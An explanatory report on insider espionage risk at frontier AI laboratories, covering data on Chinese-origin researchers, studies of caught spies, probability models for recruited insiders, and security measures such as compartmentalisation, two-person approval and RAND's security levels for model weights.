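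Coverage often omits the dates too. World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* gives the 38% without a year and compares it with the figure from "three years ago". The two numbers describe conferences held in 2022 and 2019, but a reader in 2026 would naturally take them to be from 2026 and 2023.

A newer figure has already been misreported in the same way. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* states that about 35% of researchers at American AI organisations are Chinese, but the original analysis counted conference authors with first degrees from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* correctly describes the 38% as top researchers at US organisations in 2022 who had graduated from Chinese universities.

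### Counts from the 2025 conference

The Economist repeated MacroPolo's analysis in 2026, and La Nación published the new version in Spanish as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. About 35% of the authors at US institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university, and about as many had one from an American university.

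In September, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published a larger count, Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). It tracked 10,280 of the 25,677 people who had papers at the same conference and also measured origin by first degree. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that about 3,500 of them worked in the United States, and only 34% of these had taken their first degree there. By this measure, about two-thirds of the top researchers in the United States came from another country. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that the share with Chinese first degrees had risen by four percentage points in the latest period.

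The Economist's 35% is three points below MacroPolo's 38%, while Ma and Yang found a rise. MacroPolo's figure could easily be several points off, so 35% need not mean a fall. Ma and Yang compared 2025 with their own, larger count for 2022, which put 46% of top researchers in the United States, against MacroPolo's 42%. As Hindustan Times notes, they depended on authors who kept structured online profiles of their education and employment, and such authors may differ from the rest. A fair reading of all three studies is that the share is somewhat more than a third, with no clear direction since 2022.

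Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The number of authors at the conference rose from 9,617 to 25,677 over the same period. If the tracked authors are typical, the number working in the United States still grew, from about 4,500 to about 8,800.

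Conference papers also represent the field unevenly. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need them to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers now work for laboratories that keep their findings private. The researchers with the most valuable unpublished knowledge are therefore among the most likely to be missing. Counting every paper wouldn't solve this. AI World analysed all the papers accepted in 2025, but by the institutions their authors listed, which don't show where those authors came from.

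### Who stays and who returns

Stay rates affect how many researchers are foreign nationals, because those who remain in the United States long enough can become citizens. *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. The data end in 2018, before the worst of the tension between the United States and China.

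Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the NeurIPS 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were working or studying at US institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese AI developer. Sampling error alone could put the 87% figure off by about seven points in either direction. Sheehan and Zhuang identified the original 100 by where their employer or university was headquartered, so a few of the 87 may work in an American company's office abroad.

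Returning to China looks far more common in The Economist's data. Among authors with a Chinese first degree and a graduate degree from another country, 12% were back in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. This is compatible with the Carnegie result because Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group already established in the United States, while The Economist compared a new set of authors at each conference, including people who had studied in any foreign country and gone home straight after graduating. Together, the studies suggest that established researchers mostly stay and that more of the younger ones leave. Fewer Chinese researchers also go abroad in the first place. According to Hindustan Times' account of Ma and Yang's data, in 2022 China kept 57% of the top researchers it had educated, and in 2025 it kept 69%.

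Scientists who are not Chinese, or who work outside AI, also leave the United States. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) matched American dissertations with their authors' later publications, and inferred that a scientist had moved abroad when a year's papers listed more foreign addresses than American ones. This method loses track of anyone who stops publishing, as many people do when they join a frontier laboratory. Moving home is an ordinary change of job, and none of these studies treats it as a sign of spying.

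Far less is known about researchers from other countries whose governments have threatened emigrants' relatives. MacroPolo counts Iran and Russia as part of Asia, alongside Japan and India, so its regional totals can't show how many researchers came from Iran or Russia. In 2019 about 11% of the top researchers at US institutions came from India and about 11% from Europe, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which judged origin by birth or education, used an older sample that included 50 leading US researchers from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan.

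### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

The most quoted figure for a single laboratory concerns the superintelligence team that Meta set up in 2025. An X user posted what was supposedly a list of its 44 members and attributed it to an anonymous Meta employee. Half of the members (22) were "from China" and 75% (33) were first-generation immigrants, according to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*. The user did not explain in the post whether "from China" referred to birth, citizenship or education.

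The evidence is better for a smaller group. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced the team were immigrants, and that seven were born in China. But these were star recruits whom Meta had hired in a hurry, many from its rivals, so they are a poor sample of Meta's other AI staff and a worse sample of staff at other companies.

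OpenAI's figure is much lower. The Economist found that 15% of the 483 people credited with contributing to GPT-5, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. MacroPolo counts only first degrees, so by its method the share of Chinese origin would be at most 15%. The list included marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers. If researchers made up 60% of the list and all 72 were among them, the share among researchers would be about 25%, still well below 38%.

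The only public data on foreign nationals at Anthropic is visa data. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 the company had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers temporarily. According to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H 1B*, Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63. These totals exclude permanent residents and people on other visas, may include staff who have since left, and don't show which countries the workers came from.

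### From a first degree to a relative abroad

Conference authors and laboratory staff are different populations, though they overlap. Of the 87 people Sheehan and Zhuang found still at US institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the 41 were at seven large technology companies, including Apple and Tesla as well as Google and Meta. Only some of them could have worked on frontier models.

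A researcher's origin as recorded in talent studies can differ from their citizenship. A Chinese citizen who started at an American university at 18 counts as American in origin, while someone who graduated in Beijing in 1998 and has been a US citizen for 15 years counts as Chinese. Permanent residents can usually apply for citizenship after five years, and the high stay rates make it likely that many researchers who came before 2015 have done so. But many Chinese applicants wait years for permanent residence, and no talent study reports how many have become citizens.

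Subtracting naturalised researchers from the 38% would give a better estimate of foreign nationals, but a less accurate one of people with relatives within a foreign state's reach, because naturalised researchers often still have relatives abroad. The talent figures also leave out people with American first degrees who have family in China by birth or marriage.

Finally, not every researcher at a laboratory knows something worth stealing. One who studies how customers use a chatbot may know little about how the company trains it. Other people with valuable access, such as the engineers who run the computing clusters and the assistants who keep executives' calendars, are unlikely to appear in a sample of conference authors. How likely any of these people is to be recruited is a separate question.

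### An example with 1,000 researchers

Suppose that a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and that MacroPolo's 38% holds there, so that 380 took their first degrees in China and 620 did not. Apart from the 38%, the numbers in this example are invented. Half of the 380 have become US citizens, and 5% of the 620 are Chinese nationals. 90% of the 380 and 10% of the 620 have close relatives in China. A quarter of the people with such relatives know secrets that a foreign state would want. Another 80 researchers have no relatives in China but have some in other states that use this kind of pressure.

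| Group | Calculation | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 0.38 × 1,000 | 380 | 38% |
| Chinese nationals | 190 + 31 | 221 | 22% |
| Close relatives in China | 342 + 62 | 404 | 40% |
| Close relatives in China and valuable secrets | 0.25 × 404 | 101 | 10% |
| Close relatives in China or in another such state | 404 + 80 | 484 | 48% |

Estimates based on the same 38% range from 10% to 48%, depending on the question. The share of researchers with close relatives in China can be calculated without the naturalisation rate. It is *ad* + *b*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees, *a* is the share of that group with close relatives in China, and *b* is the share of all other researchers with such relatives.

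The result also depends heavily on *d*, which people usually take from the conference. If the laboratory looked more like the list of GPT-5 contributors, with a *d* of 15%, the share with relatives in China would fall from 40% to 22%, and the number who also knew valuable secrets would fall from 101 to 55.

A laboratory that used Chinese nationality as a stand-in for family ties to China would flag some researchers without close relatives there and miss others who have them. If naturalised researchers have relatives in China as often as the others in their group, and all 31 Chinese nationals with foreign first degrees have them, a nationality check would pick out 221 people, of whom 202 (171 + 31) have close relatives in China and 19 do not. It would miss another 202 people who do, half of all those with close relatives there.

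### What the laboratories know about their staff

Laboratories could replace several of these invented numbers with real ones. They have job applications that list degrees, and immigration papers for the workers they sponsor. American employers must also check each new employee's right to work and record whether the person claims to be a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work.

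At least one laboratory can apparently use such records quickly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended access to the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. To comply, Anthropic presumably had to identify which employees the rule covered, but it has not published the number. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

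Even that list would not have included every foreign national, because American export rules normally do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Linwei Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, so he would not have been on a similar list at Google when he began copying files in 2022.

Laboratories also record who can open which code, documents and models. A laboratory could combine these records with personnel files to count the foreign nationals who have access to its weights or main training methods, and publish the totals without naming anyone. The frontier laboratories do not publish such totals. They have some reason for caution, since a breakdown by team could help an intelligence service decide which teams to target.

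Family ties are harder to count, because an ordinary employer has little reason to record where an employee's parents live. A laboratory could work out *d* in the formula above from its own files, but it would have to ask its staff for *a* and *b*, and the employees with the most to fear from the question might not answer truthfully.

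## Estimating the risk from recruited insiders

In October 2026, Jacob Coxon told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that he was 90% sure China had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the main stage of training a model.

Infobae gives the fullest account of Coxon's reasons. He said people inside the companies talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, and that the companies do not run background checks on staff whose work could lead to a superweapon. Neither reason is evidence of a spy. Employees may joke about spies because they have noticed something odd, or because they have read about espionage in the news. Weak vetting would make it easier for a spy to get in, but doesn't show that one has. Coxon named nobody and said he was not an expert in security procedures. He also said he did not want a witch hunt, and when Bet-David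 mentioned an Asian American executive at OpenAI, he replied that he did not consider the man a spy. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring rules like those in the aerospace industry.

In World Journal's account, Paul Triolo said on social media that the claim seemed very irresponsible, but did not say it was false. Other people with inside knowledge have made similar claims. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he assumed that foreign spies had already obtained sensitive information from AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He was asking the US government for help at the time, and Techzine mentions no specific case.

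Coxon's 90% figure is a statement of personal confidence. Nobody has counted the spies in AI laboratories, and the closest substitutes for a count are studies of people caught spying elsewhere.

### Americans caught spying since 1947

The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre keeps a database of Americans who spied. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to study 209 citizens. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related offence. Herbig also included people who defected, died before trial or made a deal with prosecutors, if there was clear evidence against them. Coders worked mainly from press reports, books and other public sources, and gave each person a main motive and sometimes one or two lesser ones. Herbig acknowledges that assigning motives was subjective, and that spies tend to describe their motives favourably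 once caught.

She grouped the spies by when they began spying. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, and "ingratiation" means wanting to please someone.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
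| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Coercion was the main motive for five of the 209 spies, and all five began before 1980. It played some part in 11 cases, only four of them since 1980. The category includes blackmail, so threats to relatives abroad account for at most some of these cases. If coercion had been the main motive for 2% of spies since 1980, there would be only about a 6% chance of finding no such case in a random sample of 141. The true share among caught American spies is therefore probably below 2%.

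Many more spies had relatives abroad than were coerced. Of the 67 most recent spies in Herbig's study, 31 had foreign relatives, and nine of those were born in the United States. Someone with an aunt in Havana may spy out of sympathy with Cuba or because he needs money, without anyone threatening the aunt. Herbig does not report how many loyal Americans in similar jobs had foreign relatives, so we can't tell from these figures whether having them raises the risk of spying.

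Herbig could classify how 66 of the recent spies began spying. Most of them, 39, volunteered, while foreign intelligence services recruited 16 and friends or family members recruited 11. A laboratory that watched only the employees whom a foreign service could pressure would miss the volunteers.

The comparison with AI laboratories is loose because Herbig counted only American citizens, while many laboratory researchers are foreign nationals, and because most of the spies she counted took government secrets. But 29 of the 67 recent spies had no security clearance when they began spying. Some used an accomplice who had access, and others passed on unclassified material.

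### Country of birth and ethnicity

Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, identified 1,485 people, both citizens and foreigners, who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States and 12 had unknown origins. The yearly chance of being an identified spy was about 1 in 2.2 million for a foreign-born person, roughly six times the 1 in 13.1 million chance for a native-born person. Nowrasteh is director of immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration.

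Nowrasteh defines a spy very broadly. By his percentages, about 55% of the cases were violations of the Arms Export Control Act, which covers offences such as selling weapons to drug cartels. He counted 172 spies born in Mexico, nearly as many as the 184 born in China, and many of the 84 born in Iran had broken the American embargo on that country. Firms were the victims in only 16.3% of cases, or about 240 in 30 years, which is eight a year. The ratio of six may therefore reflect arms smuggling and sanctions violations more than theft from companies. Nowrasteh concluded that the danger did not justify a ban on immigration from China, but did justify excluding suspected spies under existing law.

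In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, the legal scholar Andrew Kim examined company secrets more directly. He took a random sample of 136 cases brought between 1997 and 2015 under the Economic Espionage Act, which created the two offences prosecutors used against Linwei Ding. Court records don't usually give a defendant's ethnicity, so Kim inferred it from the 187 defendants' names. Names can mislead about ancestry, and they don't show citizenship or where someone's relatives live.

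People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants up to 2009 and 52% afterwards. Over the whole period, prosecutors never proved a serious crime against 21% of the defendants with Chinese names, compared with 11% of those with Western names. In these cases a jury acquitted the defendant, prosecutors dropped all the charges, or the defendant admitted only to making false statements and received probation. Kim suggests that up to one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may be innocent, though he accepts that a failed prosecution does not prove innocence.

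Almost half of Kim's cases concerned secrets allegedly taken to benefit an American company or person, and about a third concerned Chinese beneficiaries. The "economic espionage" defendants in these statistics are often employees who copied files before joining a competitor.

Kim could not tell whether the Chinese share rose to 52% after 2009 because people of Chinese descent stole more or because they drew more attention. Failed prosecutions explain little of the rise. If cases went unproven at the rates he found for the whole period, removing them would lower the share only to about 50%. If bias produced much of the rise, most of that bias must have arisen earlier, when investigators chose whom to look at.

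### Who gets caught

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 employees each contain ten thieves. Investigators examine half of the first group and a tenth of the second, and recognise every thief they examine. On average, they catch five people in the first group and one in the second. The first group then appears five times as dangerous, although both contain the same number of thieves. If the investigators respond by moving more staff to the first group, it will look even worse in next year's figures.

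The US Justice Department concentrated on China, and in 2018 it named one such effort the China Initiative. It may have had good reason. If China runs more operations than other countries and prefers to approach people of Chinese descent, a focus on China will produce many Chinese defendants even without prejudice. A larger threat, a closer search or both could explain the arrests, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

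Skilled spies are also harder to catch than clumsy ones. Nowrasteh thinks China relies heavily on amateurs who know their technical field but not how to steal, and that many of them are caught through basic mistakes. If he is right, the public record overrepresents amateurs relative to trained agents, and the spies it leaves out may have done more damage.

Some cases take decades to become public. Marta Velazquez began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, and her indictment was not made public until 2013. Herbig found that 37% of the spies who began before 1980 lasted five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began after 1990, and called the decline heartening. Part of the decline may be due to when the study ended. Someone who started in 2012 and is still spying could not have been in a study that ended in 2015, whereas most of the long spying careers of the early Cold War had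 been discovered by then.

Some spies escape detection, so counts of known spies give only a minimum for the total. These counts are even less reliable for comparing groups, because the share of spies who escape detection may differ from one group to the next.

### The chance of at least one

Let *p* be the chance that a given employee becomes a recruited insider in a given year. The chance that he does not is 1 − *p*. If employees' chances are independent, the chance that none of *N* employees does so over *t* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N·t* times. The chance of at least one recruited insider is therefore

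1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N·t*).

All the inputs below are illustrative, because nobody knows *p* for an AI laboratory. For 1,000 employees over three years, the results are:

| Yearly chance per person (*p*) | Expected recruited insiders | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 95% |

Nowrasteh's rates are close to the first row, but they average over whole populations, including children and people with no access to anything a foreign state wants. They also leave out undetected spies. The rate at a frontier laboratory could well be a hundred times higher, but none of the three studies shows that it is.

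Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 employees have relatives through whom a foreign state could pressure them. If each of the 300 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being recruited each year, the chance that at least one is recruited over three years is about 9%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, it is about 59%. If the other 700 each have a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 while the 300 remain at the higher rate, the expected number of recruited insiders over three years rises from 0.9 to 1.11, and the chance of at least one in the whole laboratory is about 67%.

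If the laboratory excluded the 300, the chance would fall to about 19%, partly because it would have fewer staff. If it filled their posts with people whose chance of being recruited was 1 in 10,000, the figure would be 26%. The benefit depends entirely on the assumption that family leverage makes recruitment ten times as likely. If the 300 were no more likely than anyone else to be recruited, replacing them would not reduce the risk. No study has measured the ratio, and Herbig's finding that coercion is rare among known spies gives some reason to doubt that it is as high as ten.

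When recruitment is rare, the chance of having no spy is close to *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number of spies. A 90% chance of at least one spy at OpenAI and Anthropic combined therefore implies *m* = −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Coxon said that there were spies at both companies. If the two companies' chances were independent, 90% confidence in that claim would require about three expected spies at each.

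If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them over three years (an invented figure), 2.3 expected spies would mean a yearly chance of about 1 in 13,000 per person. That is around 170 times Nowrasteh's rate for foreign-born people. His rate is lower partly because he counted only people who were caught and averaged over millions who had nothing to steal. Coxon's number could be right, but so could one a tenth as large, which would put the chance of at least one spy at about 21%.

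No public case has exposed a Chinese recruit at either company, but this is only weak evidence against his estimate. Suppose the initial estimate is 2.3 expected spies, and each had a 20% chance of public exposure by now. The absence of any exposure would then lower the chance of at least one spy from 90% to 84%. If each had a 50% chance of exposure, it would fall to 68%.

The formula assumes that each person is recruited independently, but spies often recruit one another. Velazquez introduced Ana Montes to Cuban intelligence, and Montes went on to become the top analyst on Cuba at the Pentagon's intelligence agency. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana furniture importer who worked for China, obtained secrets from a retired Air Force officer he knew from his country club and from a Pentagon weapons analyst he met at a party. He told both men that their information was going to Taiwan. For the same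 expected number of spies, this clustering lowers the chance that a lab has any, but makes the outcome worse if it does.

Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect. If a laboratory with 1,000 staff thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one recruited insider over three years is the average of 26% and 95%, or about 60%. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula would give 81%, which is too high.

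### Screening 1,000 employees

Suppose one of the 1,000 employees is a spy and the laboratory has a test for spies. The test's sensitivity, the share of spies it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of innocent people it clears, is 95%. Both figures are invented.

The test has a 90% chance of flagging the spy and a 10% chance of missing them. It also flags 5% of the 999 innocent employees, or about 50 people. The chance that a flagged person is the spy is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 50), or about 1.8%.

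Giving the flagged employees a second test of the same quality would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two or three innocent people would fail both, and the chance that someone who failed both was the spy would rise to about 24%, but the chance of missing him would also rise, from 10% to 19%. In practice the errors are likely to be related, because whatever made an innocent person look suspicious the first time, such as frequent trips to see a sick parent, would probably do so again. For someone flagged by a single test to have a roughly even chance of being the spy, the test would have to clear 99.9% of innocent employees.

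Having relatives abroad is a much worse test. In the earlier example with the higher rate, it flags 300 people, and an expected 0.9 of them become recruited insiders within three years. That is 0.3% of those flagged, about a sixth of the hypothetical test's 1.8%. Screening for relatives abroad also misses about a fifth of the expected recruited insiders, who are among the other 700 employees.

Investigations can do great harm to people flagged by mistake. In May 2015 armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the chair of Temple University's physics department, at his home. Prosecutors accused him of sending China the design of a secret device, and the university put him on leave and removed him as chair. Prosecutors dropped all the charges months later, after it emerged that the design he had sent was for a different device and was already public. Prosecutors also accused Sherry Chen of taking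 government flood data, and she lost her job even after they dropped the case.

Kim thinks that prosecutors sometimes file charges too early, because ambiguous evidence looks stronger to them when the suspect is Asian or because they overestimate the risk that the suspect will flee. Four defendants in his sample did flee, all of Chinese descent. He also warns that punishing innocent researchers for misstatements to investigators discourages others from talking to them.

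### What holds for any likely rate

As *p* increases from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the chance that a laboratory of 1,000 people gains a recruited insider within three years rises from almost zero to almost 100%. Coxon's estimate of 90% and a sceptic's 10% both fall within this range, and no available evidence narrows it enough to say whether a particular laboratory has a recruited insider.

The chance that any particular employee is a recruited insider is low. Even at a recruitment rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, 99.7% of employees would not be recruited within three years. If Coxon is right about both companies, someone who suspected a Chinese colleague because of his claim would still almost certainly be wrong.

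The value of limiting access is easier to establish than the value of excluding a group, which depends on a ratio that nobody has measured. The expected number of recruited insiders who can reach a secret is proportional to the number of people who can reach it, whatever *p* is, so a laboratory can reduce the risk without knowing whether it has a spy or who the spy is. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 500 would reduce the chance that at least one of them becomes a recruited insider within three years from 26% to 14% at the lower of the two main rates, and from 95% to 78% at the higher one. With 20 people, the chance would be about 0.6% at the lower rate and 6% at the higher one.

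## Security measures inside the laboratories

Since a laboratory can't know whether it employs a recruited insider, much of its security limits what any one person or stolen account can reach. How well a measure works depends on whom it has to stop. An outside intruder must first learn the laboratory's systems, while a paid insider already knows them and wants to keep spying undetected. A coerced insider has the same access but would usually rather stop, and so may welcome a control that a paid insider would try to evade.

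### Compartmentalisation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, and illustrate it with an invented company. Dr. Chen, who chooses the company's training data, needs to know how a valuable training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. Under an informal need-to-know rule, the recipe's owners send her a summary of the part she needs. In a stricter version, each compartment has a codeword, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. In the strictest version, she does not know who works on the recipe.

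Under a need-to-know rule, a researcher who needs only a summary of a method cannot open the full instructions, and neither can an intruder using her login. The rule also limits what she can take if someone has bribed or threatened her, but she can still ask colleagues for more and appear to have a good reason.

Compartments reduce what a recruited insider can take, although they don't make it less likely that a laboratory has one. Suppose a laboratory divides its staff and secrets evenly among ten compartments and has three recruited insiders, placed at random. Together, the insiders can reach an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 2.7, compartments instead of all ten.

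The calculation no longer holds if one of the three is a senior researcher who belongs to every compartment. AI research needs such people because advances often combine ideas from several teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn about internal AI assistants. An assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal a secret to someone who doesn't have access to the file containing it.

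### Two-person approval, data limits and monitoring

Under a two-person rule, nobody can open or copy the most sensitive material alone. An intruder has to control two accounts, and a paid insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague. The rule may help a coerced insider most, because he can truthfully tell the person threatening him that he can't get the file by himself. It fails when people approve requests out of habit. A busy engineer may approve a teammate's request as readily as a colleague at Google allegedly scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him. The rule also can't cover material that people need to read every day.

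Limits on outgoing data protect model weights well because the files are large, but they protect text poorly. At its stricter security levels, RAND recommends hardware that enforces the limit, so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful. For documents, companies use data-loss-prevention software, which scans outgoing messages and file transfers for sensitive material. It may catch an employee who emails a labelled document to himself, but it can't stop him from describing the contents in conversation.

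Monitoring software learns each account's normal activity and flags departures from it. It is most likely to catch intruders, because they have to explore the network. An insider can keep to files that his job gives him reason to open, which makes him harder to detect. A coerced insider is slightly easier to spot if the people threatening him demand something outside his own project.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two older methods. When an employee takes a compulsory holiday, a substitute does the job and may notice something odd. A canary trap gives each team a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies the team it came from. The trap works only if the laboratory sees the leaked copy, which an intelligence service may keep secret. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios (*U.S. AI companies face daunting espionage risks*, 2024)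 that insider theft is hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees".

### Searches for listening devices

RAND's third security level already includes routine, meticulous searches of the premises for unauthorised devices. Radio sensors can detect a hidden transmitter, and a network scan can reveal a camera connected to the office Wi-Fi. These tools are unlikely to detect a recorder that only stores sound, so someone also has to search the rooms physically, including places such as behind the television.

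Even a thorough search can miss a good listening device. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a microphone with no power source, which worked only when someone outside aimed a radio signal at it. The Americans did not discover it until 1952.

Searches for planted devices work equally well whether a paid insider, a coerced insider or a cleaner planted them. They do not stop an intruder who turns on a laptop's microphone from another country, or a person in the meeting who remembers what was said. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether laboratories should also use soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states.

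### Vetting, travel and threats

Checks before hiring can expose applicants who use false identities, which Anthropic says it has encountered, but they are much less useful against someone who becomes a spy later. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that employers tend to verify people's identities and then trust what they do. Nahum has a commercial interest in this claim, but Ding's case supports it. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the copying began, and vetting during his employment might have turned up his two outside companies.

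A coerced insider can pass security checks because he may have a clean record, no debts and no second job. Questions about his family may reveal that he is vulnerable to coercion, but they also flag many people who will never be threatened.

C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports warnings that AI tools confuse the timing and nature of research partnerships, so an old, open collaboration may look current. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for security clearances, said that such tools are very useful for finding patterns in large datasets but that human analysts have to assess context and intent.

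Travel reporting lets a laboratory suspend an employee's access while he is away and lend him an empty laptop, so an official at an airport has less to take. A paid insider can still lie about his trip or meet his contact without travelling. Routine conversations before and after each visit make it easier for a researcher under threat to mention that someone asked strange questions, but they don't protect his parents. The strictest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe would let a laboratory forbid some trips, which might prevent a researcher from visiting a dying relative.

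A confidential channel for reporting threats is the only one of these measures aimed directly at coercion. An employee could tell a small, trained team about a threat, and the team could contact the FBI and quietly reduce the employee's access. The closest measures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme are whistleblower protection and a duty to disclose relationships that could create a risk of coercion. Employees would disclose those relationships before anything has happened, but an employee who has already been threatened needs help responding. No frontier laboratory appears to have publicly described a confidential channel for reporting such threats.

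A channel for employees to report pressure from a foreign intelligence service would have to run outside ordinary email and chat, because a service that had broken into those systems could find out that its victim had reported it. The channel would also fail if employees expected to lose their jobs for using it. A laboratory can promise discretion, but not total secrecy if it may have to give evidence in court.

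### The measures compared

No published trial compares these measures, so the ratings below are estimates based on how each one works.

| Measure | Outside intruder | Paid insider | Coerced insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalisation | Strong: one account opens one area | Moderate: leaves him his own work and what colleagues tell him | Moderate: leaves him less to hand over |
| Two-person approval | Strong unless he controls two accounts | Moderate: a colleague may approve out of habit | Strong: gives him a truthful excuse |
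| Limits on outgoing data | Strong for weights, weak for text | Strong for weights, useless against memory | Strong for weights, useless against memory |
| Monitoring of unusual access | Moderate: exploring looks odd | Weak if he keeps to his own files | Weak to moderate: he may have to go outside his project |
| Searches for listening devices | Weak: miss hacked laptops | Moderate | Moderate |
| Vetting | None, except against false applicants | Weak to moderate: may reveal money or a second job | Weak: his record is clean |
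| Travel reporting | Weak: protects devices abroad | Weak: he can lie | Moderate: gives him a chance to talk |
| Confidential channel | None | Weak: colleagues may report his approaches to them | Strong if he trusts it |

None of the eight does much about a researcher who passes on, from memory, what his own job requires him to know.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND matched its five categories of attacker with five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything below it.

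| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | A lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders, with up to $1 million | Few people with access, approval by several people, software that makes copying difficult |
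| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state service, with up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND's scheme first includes insiders at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The insiders considered at SL3 have good access but few resources, such as a disgruntled employee. An insider backed by a foreign intelligence service probably belongs at SL4 or SL5, because RAND counts human intelligence among the skills of a state operation.

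At SL5, the top level, a laboratory would keep its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. It would guard them as the US government guards its most secret compartmented information, and use only software and hardware it made itself or bought from an extremely reliable source. RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving this level was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Much of the difficulty is commercial, because a model that earns money has to serve customers over the internet, and RAND thought standard products could not defend any connected system against a determined and capable state.

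The levels are based on expert judgement rather than test results, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. A few thought that SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could significantly hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, which others thought unnecessary or impractical.

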